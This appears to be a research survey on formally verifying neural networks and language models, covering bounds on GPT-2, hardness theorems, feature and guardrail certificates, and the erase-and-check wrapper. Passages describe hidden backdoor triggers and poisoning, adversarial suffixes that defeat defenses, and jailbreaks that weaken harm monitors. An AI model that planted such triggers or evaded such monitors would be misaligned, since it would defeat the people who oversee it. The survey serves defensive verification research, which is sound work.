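Outside the competition, several groups have certified parts of GPT-2. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) bounds attention scores with polynomial zonotopes, which keep products of coefficients as separate terms instead of enclosing them between planes. With 768 numbers per token, one score would have about 590,000 such terms, so the method computes the bound directly from the score's formula without storing them. This takes about a second per sample. The method also bounds attention scores in the second layer of GPT-2 and GPT-2 medium,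 using a linear approximation to carry the region through the first layer. In these tests, CROWN did worse than plain intervals on GPT-2, unlike in Ataei's comparison.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, certified how closely small interpretable networks match individual layers of GPT-2. Verifiers do not yet scale to the full model, so Ladner and Althoff built a separate input region for each layer from the vectors that altered prompts produce there. Loose bounds from earlier layers therefore don't affect the certificate for a late layer, but that certificate doesn't cover every prompt in the original set.

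Long inputs are a separate difficulty. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* also tested certificates in which the one token whose embedding varies lies up to 1,024 tokens before the end. For a GRU, an older recurrent design, a zonotope bound took 0.09 seconds to compute at a distance of 16 tokens and 8.3 seconds at 1,024. At 1,024 tokens, the certified radius was less than a tenth of its value for an adjacent token on every document. With plain intervals on Mamba, a newer design that some language models use, the radius shrank much less, and the median at 1,024 tokens was still at least a tenth of the radius at one token.

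The table lists the largest results of each kind. The six-layer text classifier is the one that BuFFeT verified.

| Model | Part verified | Region | Property | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, 138 million parameters | Whole network | One pixel to all pixels | Class unchanged | Up to 6 hours for 18 problems |
| Vision transformer, 76,000 parameters | Whole network | Every pixel, by 1/255 | Class unchanged | Up to 100 seconds |
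| Six-layer text transformer | Whole classifier | One word's embedding | Class unchanged | 16 minutes |
| GRU text classifier | Whole classifier | One embedding, 1,024 tokens back | Class unchanged | 8 seconds per bound |
| GPT-2 small, 124 million parameters | One attention head | Five token vectors, by 1% | Output in one direction | 22 seconds |
| GPT-2 small | Attention in one layer | Vectors near a sample | Attention scores | 1 second |
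| GPT-2 small | One layer | Hull of vectors from altered prompts | Match with interpretable network | Several proofs per bound |

Some researchers now aim to verify larger models. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) applies to verification the techniques developers use to spread large models over many processors. NeuralSAT's developers proposed ZonoGPT in September 2026 as a step towards verifying large GPT models.

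Current language models are far larger than anything in the table. Kimi K2, an open-weight model that Moonshot AI released in 2025, has a trillion parameters. That is about 8,000 times as many as GPT-2 small, which verifiers have handled only in parts, and 13 million times as many as the larger vision transformer, which they have handled whole.

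## Is the difficulty in the tools or in the problem itself?

Better algorithms and faster hardware have let verifiers handle larger models. This progress may not continue indefinitely, because several theorems show that some versions of the problem are hard for every algorithm. Each theorem assumes a particular class of models and prompt sets, and how much it implies about a deployed language model depends on those assumptions.

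### ReLU networks

Guy Katz and colleagues, who introduced the verifier Reluplex in 2017, proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Verifying here means deciding whether some input in a region violates a given property. This problem is in the class NP because running the network on a violating input quickly confirms the violation. "Complete" means that the problem is at least as hard as every other problem in NP, including many scheduling and logic problems for which nobody knows an algorithm whose running time always grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists, an assumption written P ≠ NP.

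One layer of ReLUs is enough to show why. Take a logic puzzle with true-or-false variables and a list of clauses, such as "x1 or not x2 or x3", and ask whether some assignment satisfies all the clauses. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the expression

1 − ReLU(x2 − x1 − x3)

equals 1 if the assignment satisfies this clause and 0 if it doesn't. Adding up one such expression per clause gives a network whose output is the number of satisfied clauses. Its largest output equals the total number of clauses exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a fast and exact verifier could solve every puzzle of this kind. Allowing inputs between 0 and 1 doesn't help. The designer can subtract a large multiple of x − ReLU(2x − 1) for each variable, which is 0 at both ends and positive in between, so the worst case still occurs at zeros and ones.

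A counterexample is always short because it is just an input, but a proof that none exists may be long. Most researchers believe that, in any proof system, some networks that meet their threshold have only extremely long proofs of it.

### Texts of any length

For a transformer, the matching question is whether any text makes the model accept, which here means that g exceeds t. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) proves that this question is undecidable for a class of encoders that theorists often study, meaning that no algorithm can answer it correctly for every encoder in the class. These encoders read texts of any length, and each head attends only to the positions with the highest score.

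The proof turns a tiling puzzle into an encoder. The puzzle is to decide whether tiles from a given set can fill a staircase-shaped grid of some size, under rules about which tiles may be neighbors. No algorithm solves all such puzzles, because the rows of tiles can record the successive states of a computer program. The encoder reads a text that lists the tiles row by row. Its first two layers compute each tile's row and column, the third compares the tile with its neighbors, and the fourth combines the results. The encoder accepts a text only if the text describes a valid tiling, so deciding whether the encoder accepts any text would solve the puzzle.

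That left open whether the softmax attention of real models makes the question easier. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) proved that the question remains undecidable for softmax transformers with only two attention layers and no information about word order. These models can evaluate any polynomial in the number of times each token occurs. A text with three copies of one token and five of another can therefore stand for x = 3, y = 5 in an equation. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary polynomial equation has a whole-number solution, so none can decide whether such a transformer accepts at least one text.

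The problem gets harder when the model can write out intermediate steps. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (2025) proves that softmax transformers can then carry out any computation. Deciding whether such a model ever produces a given string is therefore as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary program halts, which is undecidable. Changing the architecture may not help, since *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models* (2025) gives a similar undecidability result for the family of models that includes Mamba.

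Real models have a limited context length and use a fixed number of bits, and either restriction makes the question decidable. Sälzer and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete for texts of at most n tokens, with running time measured against n. With fixed-width arithmetic and unlimited length, a model can distinguish only finitely many situations. For encoders whose position signals repeat, any sufficiently long accepted text therefore contains a stretch that can be removed without changing the output. The shortest accepted text is then at most exponentially long in the size of the model, so a search would eventually end.

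Verification could take far longer for other transformer designs. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, studied transformers in which each attention head picks out a single position. They built models whose size grows only polynomially in a number n, but whose shortest accepted text has at least 2^(2^n) tokens, which is more than 10^308 for n = 10. Under standard assumptions, deciding whether such models accept anything takes doubly exponential time. The construction relies on heads that pick the most recent of several equally good matches. If every head looks back and picks the earliest match instead, the problem falls into a class that is probably easier, where a proposed solution can be checked in exponential time. Finding a solution may still take doubly exponential time with known algorithms.

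No context window can hold a text of 10^308 tokens, so the relevant result for a deployed model is that the problem is NP-complete. The answer can always be computed in principle, but doing so may take too long.

### Verifiers that can only run the model

Agarwal and colleagues claim that a sound verifier without access to the weights must, in the worst case, try every prompt, and a short argument supports this. Suppose a verifier certifies a model after running every prompt in S except one. A second model could give the same answers on all those prompts and exceed the threshold on the remaining one. The verifier would certify this model too, so it isn't sound. Choosing prompts at random helps little, because testing a random half of S still misses a single bad prompt half the time.

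This limit doesn't apply to a developer, who has the weights. Bound propagation and branch and bound both use them.

### A single attention head

A single attention head is simple enough to show where the hardness comes from. Ataei determined how the difficulty of computing a head's largest output along a fixed direction depends on what may vary. In the table, "easy" means that an algorithm can compute the worst case to any chosen accuracy in polynomial time.

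| What varies | Exact worst case |
|---|---|
| Each score within its own range, with fixed values | Easy |
| Every token except the one at the reading position, in boxes, ellipsoids or hulls | Easy |
| Every token, each chosen from its own list | Easy |
| Two tokens in boxes, one of them at the reading position | NP-hard |
| The same two tokens, when their score has a range of 1.12 to 2 | Hard even to approximate |

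In the NP-hard case, the two tokens have fixed values of 1 and 0, so the output equals the attention weight on the first token, which rises with that token's score. The score multiplies coordinates of the query by coordinates of the key. It is largest when every coordinate is at one end of its range, so finding the worst case means choosing a sign for each coordinate. Ataei sets the head's weights so that the best choice of signs solves max-cut, the NP-hard problem of splitting a graph's points into two groups with as many connections as possible between them.

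The last row is a stronger result. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an upper bound within 0.5 percent of the output's range for every such head. In GPT-2 small, the computed score ranges reach a similar width when tokens move by about 1 percent of their length. The theorem doesn't prove that GPT-2's own heads are hard to bound, because it concerns specially built heads and uses boxes, while the tests on GPT-2 used balls. The problem is easy for two tokens in balls centered on zero when the values are fixed. Ataei leaves open how hard it is with balls when there are more tokens or the values vary.

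Lists of tokens are easy because the exact method from the previous section works for them. It tries each token allowed at the reading position, and for each one it can choose the tokens at the other positions separately. If w is the exponential of a position's score and v is its value, the head's output is the sum of w × v over all positions divided by the sum of w.

Suppose the reading position has weight 1 and value 0. The second position allows token A (weight 4, value 1) or B (weight 1, value 2), and the third allows C (weight 1, value 3) or D (weight 3, value 2). The output exceeds a number λ exactly when the terms w(v − λ) add up to more than zero, so the method looks for the token with the largest term at each position:

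1. Start with any prompt, such as A and C, whose output is 7/6.
2. At λ = 7/6, B and D have the largest terms. Their output is 8/5.
3. At λ = 8/5, B and C have the largest terms. Their output is 5/3.
4. At λ = 5/3, B and C still have the largest terms. With the reading position, the terms are −5/3, 1/3 and 4/3, which add up to zero. No other choice gives a larger sum, so no prompt has an output above 5/3.

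At each λ, the method could choose the best token at the third position without looking at the second, although that token changed from D to C as λ rose. For a first-layer head of GPT-2 and a free 20-token suffix, the set has about 10^94 prompts, but trying every token at the reading position requires computing only about 48 billion scores, which is feasible. A single head is therefore not hard to bound merely because prompts are discrete.

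The method doesn't extend to a second layer, where each vector already depends on several tokens. A better method might work for many models, but the logic puzzles show that no fast method can work for all of them, assuming P ≠ NP. To encode a puzzle, each position allows two tokens, one for "true" and one for "false". A head that attends equally to every position can collect the whole assignment, and the feed-forward layer after it can count satisfied clauses with the ReLUs described earlier. One head followed by one feed-forward layer is therefore enough to make the problem NP-hard for listed tokens.

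### Hidden triggers

The hard cases so far are artificial, but someone might build one on purpose. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The company hides a trigger in the model, so that a customer who changes the last few digits of the requested amount in the right way always gets the loan.

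One version uses a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. The altered model checks whether the input contains a valid signature and changes its answer if so. Someone who can only run the model can't feasibly find an input on which it differs from the original, because doing so would require forging a signature.

A second version hides the trigger even from people who have all the weights and the training data. The company follows the agreed training procedure but chooses its random numbers dishonestly. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can tell the resulting model from one trained honestly. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for two simple kinds of model, one of them a ReLU network with a single hidden layer, but not for language models.

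Goldwasser and colleagues call undetectable triggers a significant roadblock to certifying robustness. Suppose an ideal training method always produces robust classifiers, and a dishonest trainer can produce classifiers with triggers that no efficient test can distinguish from the robust ones. A sound verifier never certifies a classifier with a trigger. If the verifier is also efficient, it can certify almost none of the robust classifiers, because otherwise it would distinguish the two kinds. The argument assumes that the verifier has only the finished model and its training data. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer could supply the random numbers used in training, or that the trainer could prove that training ran correctly.

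This kind of secrecy requires control over more than the labels on the training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can install a trigger only through the labels of poisoned examples. A defender who has as many labeled examples as the attacker used can repeat the training and recover the rule that defines the trigger. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's and the defender's success rose together when the rule depended on one secret position in the input, and both stayed at chance when the rule was cryptographically hard to learn. The defender still needs examples of the trigger, so the result doesn't help a verifier find a first example.

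### Is safety verification incomplete in principle?

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) claims that a fixed verifier can't certify every safe behavior, however much computing power it has. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Hasan encodes an input, the model's output and a safety policy as one string x. The theorem is that, for large enough n, a sound formal system can't prove any statement of the form "x complies with the policy and has complexity above n". If it could, a short program could search through all proofs until it found such a statement and then print x, so the complexity of x would be below n.

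The theorem is correct, but the obstacle is proving that x is complex. Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974 that a formal system can't prove this for any string above some level of complexity, and adding "x complies" to the statement doesn't change that. Hasan wrongly concludes that a verifier can't certify compliance by itself for all complex strings. If the policy limits answers to 100 words, a verifier can count the words in any answer, however complex. If the conclusion were true, Hasan's recommendation to attach a proof of compliance to each answer would fail too, because Hasan defines verification as the existence of such a proof. The argument also concerns single answers, while a worst-case bound covers a set of prompts. It therefore has very little bearing on practical verification.

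The undecidability theorems imply an incompleteness result. For any sound proof system, there is some transformer that accepts no text, but the system can't prove that it accepts none. Otherwise, one could decide whether any transformer accepts a text by searching for an accepted text and for a proof that none exists at the same time, which the theorems rule out. But this result requires texts of unlimited length. For a finite prompt set, running the model on every prompt would be a proof, apart from rounding errors.

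### Can developers choose models that are easy to verify?

Hardness theorems describe the worst models in a class. A developer needs a proof for only one model, and may be able to train it so that a proof is easy to find. Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest looking for types of transformer that can't contain the huge counters their proof depends on, since such transformers might be easier to verify. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) describes general decidability results for transformers as a crucial area for future research.

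Results from small models partly support this hope. Jia and colleagues trained film-review classifiers for certification, and the classifiers' behavior could then be certified on most reviews, though they lost a moderate amount of accuracy. Language models look less promising so far. Among the transformers that Newhouse and colleagues trained, the one with the tightest Lipschitz bound predicted text much worse than an ordinary model.

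A more basic problem is that proving a bound on a capable model can require settling a hard puzzle. Suppose a prompt states a logic puzzle, proposes an assignment, and asks the model to output a certain string only if the assignment is a solution. If the model does this reliably, proving that no assignment makes it output the string amounts to proving that the puzzle has no solution. Training can't make that proof easy for every puzzle unless the model loses the ability or refuses the request. A developer could instead train the model never to output the string. The proof might then be short, because it wouldn't depend on the puzzle. So training is more likely to make proofs easy for properties that hold for a simple reason than for those that depend on the model reasoning correctly.

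The best evidence for the hope would be a language model with ordinary softmax attention, trained to be provable, whose certified bound stays close to the result of the best attack on prompt sets it was not trained on. The model should also predict text about as well as an ordinary model of the same size and handle tasks that need sharp attention, such as repeating a name from much earlier in the text. Researchers would need to train such models at several sizes to check that neither the relaxation gap nor the loss of accuracy grows with scale. Testing Ataei's proposal to penalize only the heads that are hard to certify would be an easy first step, since it could begin with GPT-2 small, where exact worst cases for single heads are already available for comparison.

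## Can a harmful feature be bounded instead of an output?

A verifier can bound a harmful feature's activation because, unlike harm in a model's output, the activation has a formula. For a ReLU feature with weights w and bias b, it is max(w · x + b, 0), where x is the model's internal vector at some layer and position. The verifier doesn't need an oracle or have to follow the text that the model goes on to generate. If the feature is in an early layer, the bounds also pass through fewer layers where they could loosen.

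A language model's activations seem to contain information about harm. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) describes small classifiers that detect harmful content from the activations of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Their F1 scores, which combine the share of harmful texts caught with the share of alarms that are correct, were 99, 83 and 84 percent on three benchmarks. But these classifiers used only the last layer's activations, so a verifier would have to compute bounds through the entire model to bound their outputs over a set of prompts.

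Right after the first attention layer, a verifier can bound a feature for every prompt the model accepts. A head's output is a weighted average of values, so along any direction it can't exceed the largest value. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* uses this fact to tighten its bounds. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, a value depends only on a token and its position, which gives about 51 million possibilities per head. A computer can try them all, take the largest for each of the 12 heads, and add the largest direct contribution of the token at the reading position. The resulting bound is sound, but it is loose because it assumes each head can attend entirely to its own worst token. In the second layer, a value depends on the whole prompt so far, so there are too many possibilities to try.

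### Staying silent and staying alert

Safety researchers might want to prove either of two properties. One is that a feature stays silent:

f(p) ≤ t for every prompt p in S.

For example, a "deception" feature might provably stay low on every prompt in a set of ordinary requests. The other is that a detector stays alert:

f(p) > t for every harmful prompt p.

This would mean no attacker could hide a harmful request from the detector by rewording it. It is harder to state because someone has to describe the set of all harmful prompts, which is Christiano's specification problem.

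A feature can be silent simply because it never fires on any prompt, so a certificate of silence is useful only with some evidence that the feature fires when the concept is present. Similarly, a detector can be alert because it fires on every prompt, so its certificate needs some evidence that the detector stays low on harmless prompts.

### A free bound from normalization

Layer normalization gives an upper bound for all prompts with almost no computation. Because it divides by the standard deviation, the squares of the vector's d entries add up to d before the learned scale and shift. The resulting vector z therefore has length exactly √d, as *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention* (2023) shows. Since a dot product is at most the product of the two lengths,

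w · z + b ≤ ‖w‖√d + b.

This bound holds in every layer and for prompts of any length. In GPT-2 small, d is 768, so a feature with weights of length 1 and no bias can't exceed 27.7. Real implementations add a small constant to the variance, which makes the vector slightly shorter, so the bound still holds.

Features usually fire far below this limit. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) notes that a ReLU feature with weights of length m and bias b fires when the vector's component along the feature's direction exceeds −b/m. This threshold has no standard value. For a rough sense of scale, *A black box made less opaque part 1*, a blog post about GPT-2 small, counts a feature as strongly active from 5.0. Its author calls this cut-off somewhat arbitrary and applies it to unnormalized vectors. A vector of length 27.7 reaches 5 if only 3 percent of its squared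 length lies along the feature's direction.

The free bound can prove that a feature stays silent only if the feature never fires on any input. If a feature fires on even one input, its threshold must be below the bound.

The limit set by normalization is more useful inside a verifier, where it stops ranges from growing without limit. According to *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, an entry's range after normalization never needs to be wider than 2√(d − 1) times its learned scale, where d is the number of entries, however loose the bounds from earlier layers were. But a verifier that keeps only these separate ranges loses the limit on total length. With d = 768, if every entry may lie anywhere between −27.7 and 27.7, a feature whose weights have length 1 and are equal in size could reach about 768.

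The learned scales and shifts, γ and β, change the formula. The bound becomes

‖γ ⊙ w‖√d + w · β + b,

where γ ⊙ w is w with each weight multiplied by the scale of its coordinate. In geometric terms, as *Geometry and Dynamics of LayerNorm* (2024) explains, the possible vectors then lie in an ellipsoid instead of a ball.

The formula doesn't apply to features computed from unnormalized vectors. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes a large collection of feature dictionaries for Google's Gemma 3 models, including transcoders, which imitate a feed-forward layer by combining a few features at a time. Their input comes directly after a normalization step, so the bound applies. The sparse autoencoders for the residual stream take unnormalized vectors, and vector lengths can differ by orders of magnitude between layers and sites. A finite bound still exists for models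 that normalize each block's input, because each block can then add only a limited amount to the stream, but these amounts add up over the layers.

### How stable are the leading features?

A verifier can prove a tighter bound only over a smaller region of vectors. Ladner and Althoff built such regions from paraphrases and studied how stable the features are and how well the networks that define them match the model. They first attacked sparse autoencoders and transcoders for five model families. For each sentence, they picked a word with several meanings, such as "culture", and recorded the 20 most active features at that word. They then changed the text before it in three ways: replacing one content word with a synonym, replacing all content words with synonyms, or having a language model rephrase the sentence.

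The table shows the overlap between the top 20 features before and after the attack, averaged over layers. Overlap is the number of features in both lists divided by the number in either, so 1 means all the features remained and 0.33 means half did.

| Model | Network | One synonym | All content words | Rephrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2 | Transcoder | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
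| Gemma 2 2B | Autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Transcoder | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Autoencoder | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Transcoder | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Autoencoder | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Transcoder | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | Autoencoder | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

These figures probably overstate what synonyms can do. Ladner and Althoff ran the altered sentences, drew a box around the resulting vectors, and used gradient search to find the worst point inside the box. That point may not match any sentence. In their main example, a request about culturing a sample in a laboratory, the permitted changes include replacing "someone" with "somebody". The search removed all four biology-related features from the top eight in Gemma 2 2B, but this does not show that changing the word to "somebody" would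 remove them.

A change in features may also reflect a real change in the model's computation, since faithful features should change when the computation does. GPT-2's predicted next token changed for 21 percent of the paraphrases that replaced one word with a synonym.

### Certifying the network that defines the features

A badly made autoencoder could produce the same harmless features for every input, so stable features are not enough. Ladner and Althoff therefore also certified how closely each network matches the layer it replaces. They ran the layer and its replacement on the same input, subtracted one output from the other, and bounded every coordinate of the difference with zonotopes. For a residual-stream autoencoder, they compared the original vector with its reconstruction. A proof took about 1.4 minutes per sentence and layer on a laptop.

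In layer 1 of GPT-2, the certified mismatch for the autoencoder was below 1, about as much as the altered inputs changed the residual stream. The certified mismatch was larger in later layers and generally larger for transcoders. The largest mismatch that attacks found also grew with depth, so loose bounds from the verifier don't explain the whole increase.

The method can also prove that a feature stays inactive throughout a box. A feature's activation before the ReLU is linear in the vector, so its range over the box can be computed exactly. For the layer-6 autoencoder of GPT-2, an unaltered sentence activated 74 of the 24,576 features on average. About 8,400 could fire somewhere in the box, and the other two thirds were proven inactive throughout it. For Llama 3.2 1B, whose autoencoder keeps only the 32 most active features, the result depended heavily on how much of the sentence changed.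 With one synonym changed, the verifier couldn't determine whether each of 5,336 of the 131,072 features in layer 1, about 4 percent, would be among the 32. With rephrased sentences, the number of undetermined features rose to 131,037.

Ladner and Althoff then retrained the layer-6 autoencoder of GPT-2 to keep the certified range of errors small. This cut the certified mismatch by about 90 percent and reduced the number of active features per sentence from 74 to 14. The bound was still large. Its median was about 50 in any one coordinate, even though no input coordinate could move by more than about 0.7 in a typical box. Retraining also made the autoencoder less accurate on unaltered text. In a separate test with very small boxes of radius 0.01, retraining raised the certified mismatch from 11 to 30.

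The leading features remained hard to certify. A feature provably stays in the top 20 if fewer than 20 others can reach its lowest possible activation. Only two or three of the original 20 passed this test, even after retraining. Ladner and Althoff attribute this to the model's fragility. The shape of the region may also contribute, because a box lets all 768 coordinates take their worst values at once, and perhaps no paraphrase does this.

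In *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) get certificates for a model as large as Llama-3-8B by bounding only its average prediction loss through an autoencoder's reconstruction. The certificates give no limit on any single prompt or feature. They count as informative if the bound is lower than the loss of a predictor that treats every token as equally likely.

### The missing link to the prompts

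Ladner and Althoff built each layer's box from sampled vectors rather than by propagating a region from the prompts through the model. The box contains the vectors of every paraphrase they ran, but they could have measured the features directly for those prompts. The certificate would add information about a new paraphrase only if that paraphrase's vector also fell inside the box, and nothing guarantees that it would.

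They propose to close this gap by chaining blocks together. The first box would enclose the embeddings of all permitted synonyms. For each block, a verifier would then prove that every vector in the block's input box produces an output inside the next block's box. If every proof succeeded, the activations for any permitted prompt would stay inside the boxes at every layer, and the separate certificates would apply to the whole prompt set without any single proof having to cover the entire model.

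The bounds for successive blocks can't yet be linked. At layer 6 of GPT-2, for example, the boxes are about five times too small to contain the output the verifier computes for the previous block. Enlarging a box also enlarges that block's output, so the next box has to grow too. In Ladner and Althoff's tests with fixed box sizes, increasing the radius fivefold, from 0.1 to 0.5, raised the median certified mismatch of the retrained autoencoder from 95 to about 18,000. They suggest spending more computation on each proof and retraining the model's own blocks to be more robust. Retraining seems more promising because it could shrink the outputs the boxes must contain, but they have not yet tried it on the language model itself.

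### Guardrail classifiers

A guardrail classifier is a model that screens prompts or replies for harm. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) tried to prove that such classifiers flag every input in a region of harmful inputs. They trained three classifiers, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. Each turns a text into a final vector x and computes the score σ(w · x + b), where σ is the sigmoid, an increasing function with values between 0 and 1.

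They ran 10,000 toxic texts through each classifier and drew boxes around the resulting vectors, rotated to fit them more closely. Because the sigmoid always increases, the lowest score in a box occurs where w · x is lowest. Each coordinate contributes separately, so the minimum is

Σ_i min(w_i l_i, w_i u_i) + b,

where l_i and u_i are the ends of coordinate i's range. Suppose the weights are 2 and −1, the bias is 0, the first coordinate lies between 1 and 3, and the second lies between 0 and 4. The minimum is 2 × 1 − 4 = −2, which gives a score of 0.12. This check is exact and takes one pass over the coordinates, even for the largest model.

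Kezins and colleagues found a counterexample in every configuration of boxes, whether they used one box per model or several smaller ones. A vector can't be turned back into text, so a counterexample may not correspond to any prompt. But some of the 10,000 real toxic texts also failed. The lowest scores were 0.070 for BERT, 0.002 for GPT-2 and 0.003 for Llama, all below the thresholds, which ranged from 0.13 to 0.80. A single box around all the texts therefore had to fail, and running the texts through the models would have revealed the weakness.

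A successful proof might not have covered many new harmful texts either. In a test with boxes drawn from 9,900 texts, only 23 percent of new toxic texts fell inside the Llama box, compared with 83 percent for GPT-2. Kezins and colleagues conclude that larger models spread harmful content over a wider region, but the number of coordinates explains much of the difference. A new vector from the same distribution falls outside the range of a given coordinate about twice in 9,900 cases. If the coordinates were independent, about 44 percent of new vectors would stay inside the box with Llama's 4,096 coordinates, and about 86 percent with GPT-2's 768.

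The second method replaces the boxes with bell-shaped distributions fitted to the toxic vectors and computes coverage, the share of each distribution that scores above the threshold. At the threshold that best balanced misses and false alarms, coverage was 90 percent for GPT-2, 80 percent for Llama and 55 percent for BERT. These are shares of a fitted distribution, not of harmful prompts. On 100 new toxic texts, the classifiers caught 85 percent for GPT-2, 100 percent for Llama and 86 percent for BERT. Lowering the threshold to 0.13 raised BERT's coverage to 100 percent, although at least one of the texts used to fit the distribution scored only 0.070, below that threshold.

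Both methods check only the final linear step. They give no guarantee about which vectors the rest of the classifier can produce from a harmful prompt.

### From a feature to behavior

Even a proof that a harmful feature stays low on every prompt would not by itself bound the model's behavior. Suppose a harmful answer appears whenever 3f_1 + 3f_2 exceeds 2, where f_1 and f_2 are two features between 0 and 1. A certificate that f_1 never exceeds 0.1 doesn't rule out the harmful answer, because f_2 alone can produce it. Ruling out harm would also require proving that the model gives no harmful answer on any prompt in the set while f_1 is low. That is another worst-case problem, and it involves all the later layers.

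A feature's label may also be wrong. A language model typically writes the label from texts that activate the feature, so the label describes those texts and not the feature's worst case. In Ladner and Althoff's example sentence about culturing a sample, the eight leading features included ones labeled "cultural practices" and "copyright / licensing". These labels may correctly describe other uses of the features but be a poor guide to what they do in this sentence.

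The dictionary may have no feature for the dangerous concept, in which case the concept can remain in the part of the vector that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. A small certified bound on this mismatch would limit how much of the concept could remain there, so it would complement a bound on features. If every coordinate of the mismatch is at most δ in size, its component along any direction in GPT-2 small is at most 27.7δ. For Ladner and Althoff's retrained autoencoder, δ is about 50, so the limit is nearly 1,400, which rules out very little.

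Experiments on harm detection suggest another trade-off in choosing which activations to certify. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) compared 38 ways of reading harm from activations in 15 models. They read the activations at the end of the user's instruction and just before the model's reply, and tested on reworded requests, persuasive framings and jailbreaks.

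Readings at the end of the instruction were largely independent of whether the model would refuse, but they weakened when the wording changed. One of them, the existing monitor Latent Guard, ranked harm less accurately in every model than a simple classifier based on the prompt's words. Readings just before the reply did better. At the same number of false alarms, they caught 44 percent of harmful prompts, compared with 32 percent for the models' own refusals. This gain tracked each model's own decision to refuse, and part of it came from refusals that the automatic labeling had missed. A jailbreak that makes a model fully willing to answer is likely to lower these readings too.

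This dependence is a weakness in a monitor, which should be independent of the behavior it checks, but it could help a certificate about behavior, because a reading close to the model's decision better predicts what the model will do. However, the decision has to be readable in the last layer, just before the reply, and a verifier that targets it there loses the benefit of stopping early.

The link to behavior is much simpler if the system acts on the detector. Suppose the software blocks every reply when the detector's score exceeds a threshold. Then proving that the score exceeds the threshold on every prompt in a harmful set also proves that the system answers none of them, regardless of the other features or whether the detector's label is accurate.

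## Can a filter or wrapper guarantee a bound for every prompt?

A wrapper is software around a language model that checks or changes its prompts and answers. A proof about a wrapper can treat the model as a black box, so it applies to a model of any size, including one available only through a company's interface. Bound propagation has so far handled only parts of GPT-2, but smoothing, one of the methods below, gives certificates for a detector built on the much larger GPT-4o.

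Most wrappers have no such proof, and many fail against a well-informed attacker. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, tested four deterministic defenses on three chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. One defense rejects improbable-looking text, and the others add reminders, examples of refusals or a trained safety text to the prompt. Llama-3-8B with any of these defenses refused at least 82 percent of harmful requests against six attacks prepared on the undefended model. When the attacker instead optimized a 20-token suffix against the whole defended system, refusals fell to zero in eleven of the twelve combinations of model and defense, and to 2 percent in the twelfth. The test counted any response without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack, so some of these responses may have been harmless.

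### Erase-and-check

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety Against Adversarial Prompting*, describe a deterministic wrapper that does have a proof. Called erase-and-check, it relies on a safety filter, which is any program that labels a text harmful or safe. To defend against suffixes of up to d tokens, it works as follows:

1. Run the filter on the prompt as received.
2. Delete the last token and run the filter again. Repeat until d tokens are gone.
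3. Reject the prompt if the filter flagged any version.

Suppose the filter flags a harmful prompt P, and an attacker appends a suffix of m tokens, where m is at most d. Deleting the last m tokens leaves exactly P, so the filter flags that version and the wrapper rejects the prompt, whatever the suffix contains. Making the other versions look harmless doesn't help the attacker, because one flag is enough for rejection.

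For suffixes of up to 20 tokens, the wrapper needs 21 checks, and these cover all of the roughly 10^94 suffixes that GPT-2's vocabulary allows. The same argument works for tokens added elsewhere, as long as the wrapper tries every deletion that might restore P. If the attacker may insert one block of up to 20 tokens anywhere, a received prompt of 50 tokens needs 811 checks. If the attacker may scatter up to three tokens, the number is

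1 + 50 + 1,225 + 19,600 = 20,876,

for deleting none, one, two or three of the 50 tokens. With up to 20 scattered tokens, it exceeds 10^14.

In 2023, Kumar and colleagues used the chat model Llama 2 as the filter and reported that the method certified 92 percent of harmful prompts against 20-token suffixes, while letting 94 percent of safe prompts through. The 92 percent is the share of 520 plain requests from AdvBench, a public list of harmful requests, that the filter flagged. They didn't need to run an attack, because the proof guarantees that the method's accuracy on attacked prompts is at least the filter's accuracy on plain ones. The figure is therefore the same for every suffix length and kind of insertion, and it is weak evidence about current filters or other kinds of request.

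The guarantee is no stronger than the filter's accuracy on plain harmful prompts. If an attacker finds a wording that the filter misses, the proof no longer applies, and the attacker may not need a suffix. The proof also doesn't cover replacing a word inside the request, because no deletion brings the original word back. A smaller gap arises when the tokenizer merges the last letters of the request with the first letters of the suffix, because deleting whole tokens may then never restore P exactly.

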